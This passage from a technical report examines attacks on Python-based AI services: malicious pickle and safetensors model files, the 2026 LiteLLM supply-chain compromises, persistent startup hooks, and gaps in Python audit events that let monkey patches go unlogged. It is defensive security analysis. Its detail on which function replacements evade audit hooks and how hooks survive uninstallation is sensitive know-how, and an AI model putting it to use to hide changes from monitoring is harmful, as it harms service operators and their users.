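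An attacker might be able to do harm by combining functions that a policy permits. PickleBall's policy for Flair allows files to call 62 functions, whereas the Flair models in the test used six. PickleBall's developers knew of no attack that combined permitted functions, but Digregorio and colleagues built a similar attack on Keras. After Keras limited model files to functions from trusted modules, mostly its own, they made a file that called an internal Keras function to turn safe mode off and then loaded a second model without that protection.

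PickleBall also assumes the library itself is safe, so if an attacker has compromised the library, the analysis could put the attacker's functions on the lists. It isn't yet fully automatic either, as the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work.

### What weights-only formats leave exposed

A file in a weights-only format cannot call functions, so developers don't have to decide which ones to allow. Safetensors, the most popular such format, stores only the weights and a small amount of text metadata. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution.

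The weights cannot be used, however, without code that defines the model's architecture. Digregorio and colleagues write that formats of this kind "merely shift the trust problem". If the architecture is already part of Transformers, the user has to trust Transformers, as most users do anyway. If the code comes from the model's repository, the user still has to enable `trust_remote_code`, and the safe format of the weights does not limit what that code can do.

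Metadata can be dangerous too, even though it is only text. Uni2TS and FlexTok both used only safetensors files when Unit 42 found their flaws. In FlexTok's case, an attacker could put the name of a function in the file's metadata. The safetensors format worked as designed, but FlexTok then called the named function.

Preprocessing is another gap. Some repositories supply their own Python code for turning text into numbers, and this code receives every prompt. Many repositories also include a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a November 2026 scan found poisoned chat templates in models stored as GGUF, another format for weights. A poisoned template can change the model's input without replacing any function, so a search for monkey patches wouldn't find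 it.

Safetensors does not protect a service from compromised dependencies. The service still imports its usual packages, and a compromised one can patch the library that reads the file.

### Loading in a separate process

An operator who needs a model available only as a pickle file can convert it to safetensors, but the conversion program normally has to load the pickle file first, which runs any code inside it. Hugging Face's serving program, Text Generation Inference, used to convert such files automatically. From version 2.0 it requires the operator's explicit permission, according to the *text-generation-inference documentation*.

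Conversion is safer in a separate process, under an account with few privileges. This process needs no passwords or network connection, and it should be able to write only to an output directory. A malicious file can still monkey patch anything in that process, but the patch affects only the converter and disappears when the converter exits. The serving process then opens a file of numbers and never runs the pickle's instructions.

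Custom architecture code is harder to isolate because the service needs it for every request. The operator can still run the model in one process and keep the customer database and its password in another. A patch in the model's process could read prompts and change replies, but it couldn't query the database directly.

The separation works only as well as the boundary between the processes, and there are several ways to lose it:

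- The converter returns Python objects instead of a plain file. Python's `multiprocessing` module uses pickle to pass objects between processes, so the receiving process could end up running the attacker's instructions after all.
- Both processes run under the same account. Code in the converter may then be able to edit the service's libraries, leave a startup hook or attach a debugger to the service.
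- Both processes use the same writable model cache. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attack in which someone replaces cached files, so that later loads run malicious code even though the original repository is clean.
- The operating system creates the serving process by copying the one that loaded the file, and the copy inherits the patch.

Conversion also preserves any change that the pickle file's code makes to the weights before the converter saves them.

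Running a suspect model in a new process isn't enough protection by itself. Ali and Case used a child process with limits on processor time, memory, open files and the number of further processes. These limits kept their monitor working if a model crashed, but they acknowledge that malicious code has the privileges of the process that runs the model. In their experiments, virtual machines that contained no sensitive data provided stronger protection.

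### Open routes and real attacks

Attacks are much rarer than repositories that could carry one. Ali and Case built a monitoring tool, ModelShield, and used it to run 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, about one in 2,600, and describe only two of them as real-world malware. They found none among 40,000 models from ModelScope and Kaggle.

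Scanner warnings suggest a much more serious problem. When Ali and Case ran four static scanners on a sample of 10,000 models, the scanners flagged 565 between them, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. That ratio is a reason for caution about larger totals, such as the 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" that Digregorio and colleagues cite from the security company Protect AI.

The real attacks in these surveys were also cruder than a monkey patch. One of Ali and Case's two malware samples tried to give the attacker remote control of the computer as soon as the model loaded, and the other sent out information about the computer. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. Its Python files were written to steal credentials from anyone who loaded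 it with `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the campaign the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Still, these surveys would probably have missed a model that did patch something. ModelShield judges a model by the system calls it makes while loading and during a trial run on made-up input. If a file replaced a function and did nothing unusual until a particular customer's prompt arrived, ModelShield would record normal behaviour and count the model as benign. The signature search by Siddiq and colleagues would also have trouble, because assigning a new function to a library's name is ordinary Python and doesn't look like malware.

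## Compromised Python packages in AI services

In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program send requests to AI models from many providers through one interface. Many companies also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that forwards all their applications' requests to these models. The gateway handles prompts and replies in readable form and stores the keys to the company's accounts with model providers, though it doesn't usually hold a model in memory.

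### LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran while building its releases, as the likely origin. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and the stolen credentials apparently let them upload packages to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's release system. LiteLLM's public source code did not contain the malicious code.

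HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains how the malicious code started. In both versions, it ran when a program imported `proxy_server.py`, a module in the gateway. An application that used LiteLLM only to call models might never have imported that module. Version 1.82.8 also had a startup hook, `litellm_init.pth`, which ran whenever Python started in an environment that contained the package.

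The malware collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other computers. It encrypted this data and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to an analysis by the security firm Endor Labs, reported in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the malware could also install a backdoor as a Linux system service and try to spread through Kubernetes, software that runs programs across groups of machines. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed the backdoor.

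Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, warned others about the malware after it badly disrupted his computer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* attributes the disruption to the startup hook, which kept triggering itself until the machine ran out of memory. Without that bug, the attack might have lasted much longer.

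LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI imposed the quarantine. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims was presumably lower. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, though eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* notes that estimates of the scale vary considerably.

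### What Python runs before the application

Python runs a standard module called `site` before the first line of the application, unless the operator turns it off. This module processes the startup files in `site-packages`, the directory where pip, Python's usual installer, puts packages. It then looks for two modules named `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`.

| File | What Python does at startup | From Python 3.18 |
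|---|---|---|
| `.pth`, line naming a directory | Adds the directory to the search path | No change |
| `.pth`, line beginning with `import` | Runs the line | Ignores the line |
| `.start` (Python 3.15 and later) | Calls the function that the file names | No change |
| `sitecustomize.py` | Imports the first copy on the search path | No change |
| `usercustomize.py` | Imports it in the same way, if per-user packages are enabled | No change |

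Python processes `.pth` and `.start` files because of their location, even if the application never imports the package that supplied them, but malicious code in an ordinary module runs only when a program imports that module. In May 2026, for example, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the package for using Mistral AI's models. According to LiteLLM's collected incident reports, the malicious code ran only when a program imported `mistralai`, not when the package was merely installed.

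A hook affects every program that uses the same Python environment. Keeping projects in separate environments limits the damage, because each environment has its own `site-packages` directory. On a build server that uses one environment for all jobs, the hook would also run in unrelated jobs, which may have access to other credentials.

A hook can also remain after its package is uninstalled. When pip uninstalls a package, it deletes only the files it listed during installation. A `.pth` file that malware writes later isn't on that list, so pip leaves it behind. OSV's *MAL 2026 10916* (2026), a record of another malicious package, warns that removing the package's modules isn't enough to stop its hook and that the `.pth` file must be deleted too.

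A startup hook would suit an attacker who wanted to monkey patch a library, because it can load and patch the library before the application imports anything, and do so again after each restart. The two March versions differed in this respect. A patch in `proxy_server.py` would have missed any module that had already saved its own reference to the patched function, while a patch in the startup hook of 1.82.8 would have run before the application's imports. However, large libraries such as PyTorch can take seconds to import, so a simple hook that loaded one to patch it would slow down every Python command, and developers might notice.

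### LiteLLM 1.107.0

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it began signing its Docker images, which package the program with everything it needs to run, and let only an account tied to a particular office laptop publish releases. On 21 October 2026, attackers still got the official system to build, sign and publish a malicious version.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file from view and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

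On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account. With that token, the attacker gained control of all the project's repositories and soon obtained the tokens of two more engineers. The attacker then switched off the protections on the release system and pointed it at a malicious copy of the source code in the repository `Berri-AI/litellm`, instead of the real one, `BerriAI/litellm`.

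Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the office-laptop rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the stricter rule might not have helped, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it.

In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found that the package added three files to `site-packages`. The first, a 12-byte file named `cook.pth`, made Python import the second, `cook.py`, which stole credentials. The third, `sitecustomize.py`, started a background process that checked a file on GitHub every hour for a server address, then downloaded and ran code from that server.

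The stealer had 16 modules to collect different kinds of data, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*, a report on an analysis by the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security. One feature specific to AI services queried LiteLLM's own database for the keys to model providers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Socket cautioned that this code shows what the attackers wanted but doesn't prove that they got it from any particular gateway.

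The attackers got some working cloud credentials. Researchers at Wiz, another security firm, saw them test stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the theft and check which AI models they could reach. Criminals use such access to run expensive models at the victim's expense.

The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the malicious Docker images were available until 14:20. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* gives Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. Several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, but LiteLLM's staff didn't learn of it until shortly before 13:00. Removing the Docker images took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to them.

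### DevGating

On 2 December 2026, the security firm Island described a campaign on PyPI that it calls DevGating. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the campaign began on 25 September and involved eight packages in four waves. The packages, one of them a mail parser, worked as advertised. Each had at most a few hundred downloads by mid-November, so the campaign was far smaller than either LiteLLM attack. It also didn't specifically target AI services, although an AI developer could easily install a small utility of this kind.

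Each wave split the malicious code between two packages from different PyPI accounts. Once the code ran, it wrote a startup hook that remained after the user uninstalled the package, and it fetched more code from a web service that the attacker could edit. In the latest wave this extra code was a harmless placeholder, but an earlier wave delivered a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Island doesn't know who installed the latest pair or whether the malicious code ran on any of their computers.

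The malicious code stayed dormant when a scanner tested a package on its own. Island therefore advises defenders to run tests with common libraries already loaded. That should help, though a tester still has to guess which libraries matter. Island also recommends reviewing a new package together with its dependencies and treating any pickle file inside a small utility as code.

### Theft and backdoors, with no reported monkey patches

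Nobody has reported that these packages replaced library functions in memory. HiddenLayer describes credential theft in the March attack, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* also describes movement through Kubernetes and a persistent backdoor. The malicious code in `proxy_server.py` was a change to a library file. Singh describes a stealer and a backdoor in the October attack, and so does Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026). The accounts of DevGating describe a startup hook and code fetched from outside.

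These cases are therefore evidence that attackers can gain access to AI services, but not that they use that access for monkey patching. The October backdoor could have been used for it, since it could run any Python code the attackers supplied, including a patch. However, the GitHub file that was supposed to name their server was empty when Socket checked it on the day of the attack.

The attackers probably had little reason to patch anything. The credentials they wanted were already in files, environment variables and a database, so the malware could copy them at once. The cryptocurrency malware that Boychenko described had to replace functions because the keys it targeted didn't exist yet. Someone who wanted to collect a company's future prompts or alter its model's replies would have a similar reason to leave a wrapper in place.

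### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning means telling the installer exactly which version of a package to use. It protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March, because that image pinned its dependencies. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version instead of a pinned one. It based the estimate on a comparison of the number of malicious downloads with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute.

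The same calculation for October gives about 20%, using Socket's figure of 23 million downloads a week and Wiz's count of malicious downloads. More teams may have started pinning after March, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources.

PyPI recommends going further and using a lock file that contains a hash of each package, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. The installer then rejects a file that has changed, even if the version number is the same. The command `pip freeze` doesn't give this protection because it records only names and versions. A hash also doesn't show that a file was safe in the first place. A team that updated its lock file at noon UTC on 21 October could have recorded the hash of the malicious release. Docker users had a similar problem because labels such as `latest` and `main-stable` look like fixed choices but pointed to the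 malicious build that day.

Another option is a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore very new releases. Both uv and pip offer one. A three-day cooldown would have been long enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI quarantined the packages within hours. GMO Flatt Security imposes a three-day delay on customers of one of its products and reported no harm among them in October.

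A cooldown works only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. It would have done little against DevGating, whose packages were still on PyPI on 2 December. Cooldowns also rely on other people installing new releases first. A user who had installed the package discovered the March attack, and if everyone had waited three days, no user could have found it that way until the cooldown ended. More encouragingly, companies that inspect new releases noticed the October problem almost immediately. Cooldowns can also delay security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing them with a scanner that finds known vulnerabilities. Some update tools already exempt such fixes.

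Signatures didn't help in October because LiteLLM's own system had signed the malicious release. In November, LiteLLM switched to a signing method that doesn't rely on a stored key. This gives attackers one less key to steal, but the October attacker didn't need to steal it because they controlled the release system.

Comparing a package with the project's public source code is a stronger check. Singh did this and found that version 1.107.0 didn't match its official tag. Compared with the closest public version, it had five edited files and the malicious folder. Four of the five edits were harmless and also appeared in genuine releases, so a reviewer needs to know which differences are normal for a project.

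### Checking for startup hooks

Operators can list the startup files in each environment and compare them with a clean installation. These include `.pth` and `.start` files in `site-packages`, and `sitecustomize.py` and `usercustomize.py` anywhere on the search path. An unfamiliar file may be legitimate. Coverage.py, a widely used testing tool, relies on a `.pth` file to start measuring a program before its first line runs, as one participant pointed out in the discussion before the Python Steering Council accepted PEP 829.

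This check would have found 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 but missed 1.82.7, which had no startup hook and whose malicious code was in an ordinary module.

The check must not start Python in the suspect environment. In March, LiteLLM told users to run `pip show litellm` to find their version, but pip is a Python program, so on a machine with 1.82.8 this would normally have run the malware again. LiteLLM gave better advice in October, telling users to delete the malicious files from the command line without using pip, stop the background process and preferably rebuild the whole environment.

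Starting Python with `-S` skips the hooks but also leaves `site-packages` off the search path. Most AI services couldn't then import their libraries, so the option is much more useful for an inspection script than for running the service.

### Replacing stolen credentials

Anyone who ran an affected version should assume that the malware copied every credential it could reach. The owner has to revoke those credentials and issue new ones, because removing the package doesn't stop attackers from using the copies. The October attackers tested stolen credentials so quickly that owners have only a few hours to do this.

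Both LiteLLM attacks followed a failure to revoke credentials properly. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach but didn't revoke the old ones all at the same time. It told customers that the attacker may have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as Aqua issued them. In LiteLLM's case, the master key stayed valid for more than four months after staff had marked it for revocation.

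If an operator puts new credentials on a machine that still has the backdoor, the attacker may be able to collect those too. It is safer to rebuild the machine first, or at least disconnect it, and issue the new credentials from a clean computer.

### Changes to PyPI and Python

PyPI receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies partly on outside researchers to find malware among them. It gives extra weight to reports from people with a good record and automatically quarantines a project when the combined weight of its reports is high enough. PyPI quarantined `telnyx`, another package that attackers compromised after the Trivy breach, this way, but only 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, over an hour slower than for LiteLLM. Automatic quarantine doesn't require an administrator to be awake, but it can't happen until reporters notice something.

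PyPI also encourages projects to use Trusted Publishers, a system that gives the release service a short-lived credential for each upload, so a thief can't use a stolen credential months later. LiteLLM adopted the system after March, but in October the attacker took over the release service and published through it.

The change to Python's startup files will take longer to have an effect. The Steering Council accepted PEP 829 on 24 April 2026, a month after the first LiteLLM attack, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*. Python 3.18, the first version to ignore the `import` lines, should arrive in 2029 if the project keeps to its yearly schedule. Many services will stay on older versions for years after that.

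Once a service upgrades, neither the hook in LiteLLM 1.82.8 nor `cook.pth` would run. The October backdoor would still start, because it was in `sitecustomize.py`. According to *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, Python imports the first module of that name it finds on the search path. An administrator's own `sitecustomize.py` would therefore have blocked the malicious one if it came earlier on the path, but few administrators are likely to have one there for that purpose.

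## What Python's audit events report about changed functions

Python 3.8, released in 2019, introduced audit events. These are notices that the interpreter sends to registered monitoring functions when a program performs a listed operation, such as opening a file or importing a module. They report some ways of changing a function, but not the simplest, which is assigning a new function to a name in a module.

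### How an event reaches a monitor

Dower specified audit events in PEP 578. For example, when a program opens a file, Python's file-opening code raises an event named `open`, whose arguments include the file's path and mode. Developers and administrators can register monitoring functions called audit hooks, which are unrelated to startup hooks. The interpreter passes the event's name and arguments to each audit hook in order of registration.

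The hook runs before Python opens the file, so it can stop the operation as well as log it, either by raising an exception or by ending the process. After an exception, Python skips any remaining hooks. Dower advises that the program should then normally exit, and he didn't intend applications to catch these exceptions and continue.

Python has no function for removing an audit hook, but it starts with none, so events go unrecorded until someone registers a hook.

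An administrator can register a hook from Python with `sys.addaudithook`, or from C, even before the interpreter starts. Dower and Heimes (2019), in *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*, describe C hooks as faster and hard to bypass, but more complex and dependent on a custom build of Python. Hooks written in Python are convenient but slow, and each covers only one interpreter, even if the process runs several.

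An audit hook also doesn't record events from before it was registered. The malicious startup hook in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran before the application, so an audit hook registered on the first line of a service would not have recorded it.

### Events that concern patching

Python's *Audit events table* lists well over 100 events for version 3.14. Most of them concern files, processes and network connections. A few can help to show that someone has changed a function:

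| Event | When Python raises it | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| `object.__setattr__` | A program changes certain attributes of a class, function or object | It makes an ordinary attribute assignment |
| `import` | A program imports a module that isn't yet loaded | The module is already loaded |
| `compile` | Python turns source text into instructions, including during an import | It loads a compiled copy from disk |
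| `exec` | A program explicitly runs a code object | It calls a function in the normal way |
| `pickle.find_class` | Python's standard pickle loader looks up a function or class that a file names | The file contains only plain values, such as text and numbers |
| `function.__new__`, `code.__new__` | A program constructs a function or code object directly | A programmer defines a function with `def` |

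The wrapper that counted calls to `statistics.mean` would leave almost nothing in a log of these events. Importing `statistics` raises an `import` event if the module isn't already loaded, but defining the wrapper with `def`, installing it by assignment, and later calling it raise no events.

If a patch arrives in a pickle file, `pickle.find_class` is the most useful event because Python raises it before calling the function named in the file. One of CPython's tests registers a hook that blocks this event. The hook stops a pickle file that calls a function but still lets a file containing only letters and numbers load.

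A real service couldn't block every lookup, because even an ordinary PyTorch model in pickle format needs a function to rebuild its arrays of numbers. But the event includes the module and function names, so a hook could check them against a list of permitted names, much as PyTorch's restricted loader does. This works only for loaders that raise the event. Dower (2017) notes in *PEP 551*, an earlier guide to monitoring Python, that a loader with its own lookup method raises no event unless its developers add one.

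Some other events cover ways of interfering with a function without replacing it. Python raises the `sys.settrace` and `sys.setprofile` events when a program registers a function to run as other code executes. Debuggers and profilers do this routinely, but it would be worth investigating in a production service. The `ctypes` module, which lets Python code call C functions and access memory directly, can also be used to interfere with functions and has its own set of events.

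### CPython's monkey-patch test

CPython's developers check the attribute-change event with a test called `test_monkeypatch`. It creates three small classes, `A`, `B` and `C`, where `C` inherits from `A`, and an object `a` of class `A`. It then registers a hook, makes six changes and compares the `object.__setattr__` events that the hook received with an expected list. This is the test in the 3.11 branch of CPython:

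| Change | Code | Event expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a class | `C.__name__ = "X"` | Yes |
| Replace its base classes | `C.__bases__ = (B,)` | Yes |
| Replace its base classes by a lower-level route | `type.__dict__["__bases__"].__set__(C, (B,))` | Yes |
| Replace a method | `C.__init__ = B.__init__` | No |
| Add an attribute to a class | `C.new_attr = 123` | No |
| Change an object's class | `a.__class__ = B` | Yes |

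The test compares the hook's list with the expected events exactly, so it would fail if replacing the method raised an extra event. A passing test therefore shows that Python does not report the replacement. This may not have been the original intention, since the comments beside the two unreported changes are "Catch attribute replacement" and "Catch attribute addition". CPython's current version of the test makes the same six changes and expects the same four events.

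PEP 578, however, lists `object.__setattr__` among its suggested events as a way to detect monkey patching. It says the event is raised for an object's `__class__` and for "any attribute on type objects". A type object is a class, and a method is an attribute of its class, so by this description replacing a method should raise the event.

The test is better evidence of what CPython does because it checks the interpreter's behaviour. The PEP leaves the choice of events to each implementation and refers readers to the documentation for their version. However, *Add documentation of undocumented audit events*, the change that described this event in Python's language reference, mentions "certain sensitive attribute assignments" but doesn't list them.

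Python reports an edit to the documentation text of a model's class but not the replacement of its `predict` method. CPython raises an audit event in the code that changes a few special attributes of a class, including its name, base classes and documentation text, but not in the code that handles ordinary assignments to a class.

Replacing a class's base classes changes the methods it inherits, and assigning to `a.__class__` gives an object all the methods of another class at once. An attacker could use either of these reported changes to alter a model's answers, but legitimate code makes such changes too. For example, PyTorch's parametrization feature, which developers use to put constraints on a model's weights, assigns a new class to the affected part of the model.

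CPython also raises the `object.__setattr__` audit event when a program replaces a function's code object or default arguments. This is helpful because checking which object the function's name points to would miss such a change.

### Functions in modules

Replacing a function in a module, as in `statistics.mean = counting_mean`, raises no audit event. Even PEP 578's broader description doesn't cover this assignment, because a module isn't a class.

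A comment by Steve Dower (2019) on Python's bug tracker confirms this. He had looked into detecting a monkey patch of `sys.audit`, the function that Python code calls to raise an event, and concluded that Python would need custom types for the `sys` module and its dictionary. Neither type would be necessary if assignments to modules already raised an event. He wasn't prepared to add them, because he thought operators had enough other ways to notice this patch, and because the patch couldn't suppress events from native code. He would accept a contribution from someone else, but expected it to be hard to get right.

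The following program shows the difference between changes that Python reports and changes that it doesn't:

```python
import statistics
import sys

class Model:
    def predict(self, x):
        return x

def double(self, x):
    return 2 * x

def report(event, args):
    if event == "object.__setattr__":
        print(args[0], args[1])

sys.addaudithook(report)

statistics.mean = statistics.median    # prints nothing
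Model.predict = double                 # prints nothing
Model.__doc__ = "A test model."        # prints the class and __doc__
double.__code__ = (lambda self, x: x).__code__

# prints the function and __code__
```

The first two assignments are ordinary monkey patches, and either could change a service's results. The hook prints nothing for them, although the last two assignments show that it's working correctly. Replacing `predict` on a single model object, instead of on its class, wouldn't raise an event either.

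A program can also replace a whole module by storing a different object under its name in `sys.modules`, the table of loaded modules. In PEP 578, Dower says Python doesn't audit assignments or insertions in this table.

Separately from audit events, PEP 578 lets an administrator register a function that checks each code file before Python runs it. The function receives the file's path and can refuse the file, for example if its contents don't match an approved copy. This could stop Python from loading an edited library, but it wouldn't stop running code from applying a monkey patch, because the patch doesn't load a file. The check also doesn't apply to pickle files, which Python opens as data.

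### The cost of reporting every assignment

Python could report many more patches if it raised an event for every assignment to a class, module or object, but programs make such assignments constantly. For example, the counting wrapper runs `calls += 1` on a module-level variable every time it is called, so an event for each change to a module's dictionary would add a log entry for every call to `mean`.

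The published measurements don't show how much auditing every assignment would slow Python down. Dower found that, with the events in PEP 578 added, the vast majority of benchmarks ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than before, which he considered negligible. He measured only the events he chose, with no hooks registered. He left out the slowdown from running a hook, reasoning that anyone who adds one has chosen to accept it.

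The slowdown would probably be much greater, especially with a hook written in Python, because a simple assignment would then involve a function call. The volume of entries might be an even bigger problem, since a log of millions of routine assignments would take a lot of storage and make one malicious replacement hard to find.

Reporting only changes to selected modules might be practical. CPython already runs an internal watcher when a module's dictionary changes, to keep cached lookups correct when lazy imports are involved, but this watcher raises no audit events. Since version 3.12, C extensions have been able to register their own dictionary watchers, so a monitor could watch a few important libraries and report only when one function replaces another. It would still have to handle the legitimate patches that testing and monitoring tools make.

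Developers who patch a library deliberately could also announce it, because any Python code can raise its own audit event with `sys.audit`. This would give investigators a list of replacements to expect, but it wouldn't reveal an attacker's patch.

### Why the designers accepted gaps

Python's developers don't present audit hooks as a way to contain malicious code. Victor Stinner (2021), a core developer, compared choosing audit events to whack-a-mole. Python reports only the operations its developers consider risky, so an attacker can abuse any operation they forgot. Stinner thought this was acceptable as long as the documentation explained it. Christian Heimes (2021), who had been responsible for the decision on PEP 578, agreed that hooks were for auditing and for analysing an event afterwards, not for building a sandbox.

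Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) added a warning to the documentation that the function is not meant for sandboxes. It also cautions that malicious code can easily disable or bypass a hook registered from Python. The documentation tells administrators to register security hooks from C before the interpreter starts, and to remove or closely monitor modules that can write to arbitrary memory.

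An entry in the audit log is good evidence that a model file looked up a suspicious function, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that nothing happened, because the attacker's code runs in the same process as the audit hook.

In PEP 551, Dower argued that partial detection is worthwhile. He assumed that some attacks would get past a company's defences and that defenders would often discover them only afterwards. He therefore ranked detecting misuse above preventing it, and detecting attempts to evade detection above both. PEP 578 adds that blocking an operation early tends to push attackers towards methods that are harder to see.

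His advice in PEP 551 was to record as many events as possible, filter them later, and copy the logs to another machine quickly. An entry that looks harmless may become important once investigators know what they are looking for, and they can't log events that have already happened. A hook that blocks an operation should write its log entry first, so that the operator can find out why the program stopped.

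Missing log entries can also be informative. Importing a module usually raises events as Python finds, opens and compiles it, so Dower suggested investigating any log that shows imports but no compilation. This check suits his proposed setup, which always loads source files. Most services use cached compiled copies, so their logs would often lack the `compile` event even when nothing is wrong.

Dower described a modified Python launcher, `spython`, to show how this might work in production. It registers a C hook before any Python code runs, sends the events to the operating system's log and prevents further hooks from being added. It also blocks lookups by the standard pickle loader, which many machine-learning services need. Official Python releases don't include `spython`, so a company would have to build and maintain its own version.

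PEP 551 has been withdrawn, with a note that readers should consult their own security experts. It recommends using an audit hook to detect attribute changes on classes, as protection against monkey patching of Python's import system. Administrators shouldn't rely on this, because CPython's test shows that the hook would receive no event for a replaced method.

Logging audit events is well suited to detecting malware like that in the LiteLLM releases, which read files, started processes and contacted servers, because Python has events for all these operations. It is less suited to detecting a patch that only alters a model's scores, since ordinary arithmetic raises no event. A log might still record how the attacker's code got in, for instance through an unfamiliar import or a strange lookup in a pickle file.

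### Running a script in a live process

Python 3.14, released in October 2025, gave authorised tools a new way to run code in a live process. A tool calls `sys.remote_exec()` with the process's ID and the path of a Python script, and the process runs the script. A tool could install a monkey patch this way, but unlike an assignment to a module, the call raises an audit event.

*PEP 768* (Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic, 2024) proposed the feature for debuggers and profilers. Earlier tools often used a general-purpose debugger such as GDB to force code into a process. This could make Python crash or hang if the code ran at a bad moment, such as while the process was allocating memory. *Treating Python's debugging woes* (Edge, 2025) reports that Memray, a memory profiler, sets breakpoints on about 80 functions to find a moment that may be safe.

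The new mechanism lets Python choose the moment:

1. The tool finds the interpreter's data in the target process's memory.
2. It writes the script's path there and sets a flag.
3. Python checks the flag at the next safe point in its main loop.
4. Python raises an audit event containing the path.
5. If no hook raises an exception, Python opens the script and runs it.

The tool writes a path instead of the code itself to stop someone from running code of their choice this way if they can write to the process's memory but can't create or change a file.

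The script can change anything a library in the process could change. Edge describes useful applications, such as turning on more detailed logging in a web service without restarting it, or listing the modules a program has loaded. The same access would let a script replace the function that prepares prompts for a model.

Edge reports that the core developer Mark Shannon calls the feature "remote execution as a service". Galindo Salgado and colleagues argue that it creates no new security concerns, because the user must already be able to write to the process's memory and put a file on the machine. They're right that it gives no new privileges, but it makes patching a live process easier and more reliable for attackers as well as developers.

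Two events record its use. The process that calls `sys.remote_exec()` raises a `sys.remote_exec` event, which includes the target's process ID. The target raises `cpython.remote_debugger_script`, with the script's path, before it opens the file. Operators should record the second event, because tools written in other languages can use the mechanism without calling `sys.remote_exec()`. A hook in the target can also block the script by raising an exception.

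Neither event includes the contents of the script. Whoever created the file can delete it, so an operator who wants to keep the evidence should have the hook save a copy. The log also won't show every change the script makes. If the script replaces `statistics.mean`, the log will contain the script's path but no event for the replacement.

The operating system controls who may attach to a process. Python's *Remote debugging attachment protocol* explains that a tool on Linux needs a privilege called `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` or an equivalent, and that security modules such as Yama can restrict attachment further. In a container, an operator may have to grant the privilege explicitly. macOS usually requires the tool to run as root, and Windows usually requires administrator rights.

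Galindo Salgado and colleagues note that some less strict Linux distributions may let a process attach to any other process under the same account. A model converter therefore needs its own account. Python's guide also gives a command that temporarily relaxes Yama's restrictions when a debugger can't attach. The change lasts until the machine restarts, so anyone who uses the command on a production server should restore the setting afterwards.

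Operators who don't need remote attachment can disable it in three ways:

- Setting the environment variable `PYTHON_DISABLE_REMOTE_DEBUG` to `1` disables it for Python processes that start with that setting.
- Starting Python with `-X disable-remote-debug` disables it for one process.
- Building Python with `--without-remote-debug` leaves the feature out altogether.

None of these settings stops someone from attaching GDB, which needs much the same permissions but doesn't raise Python's remote-script event. Production accounts should therefore not have permission to attach to the serving process, even if the operator disables the Python feature.

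## What logs and system monitors record when a replaced function runs

Operators who haven't registered an audit hook may still keep application logs and performance traces, check files for changes, and record system calls. How much this monitoring reveals about a monkey patch depends mainly on whether the replacement function makes system calls.

### One request through a patched service

Imagine a Python service that summarises documents. It handles each request in five steps:

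1. The process receives the request from the network.
2. The web framework decodes the request and passes the document to the service's own code.
3. The service calls `textprep.clean(text)`, a function in an imaginary library that removes stray characters.
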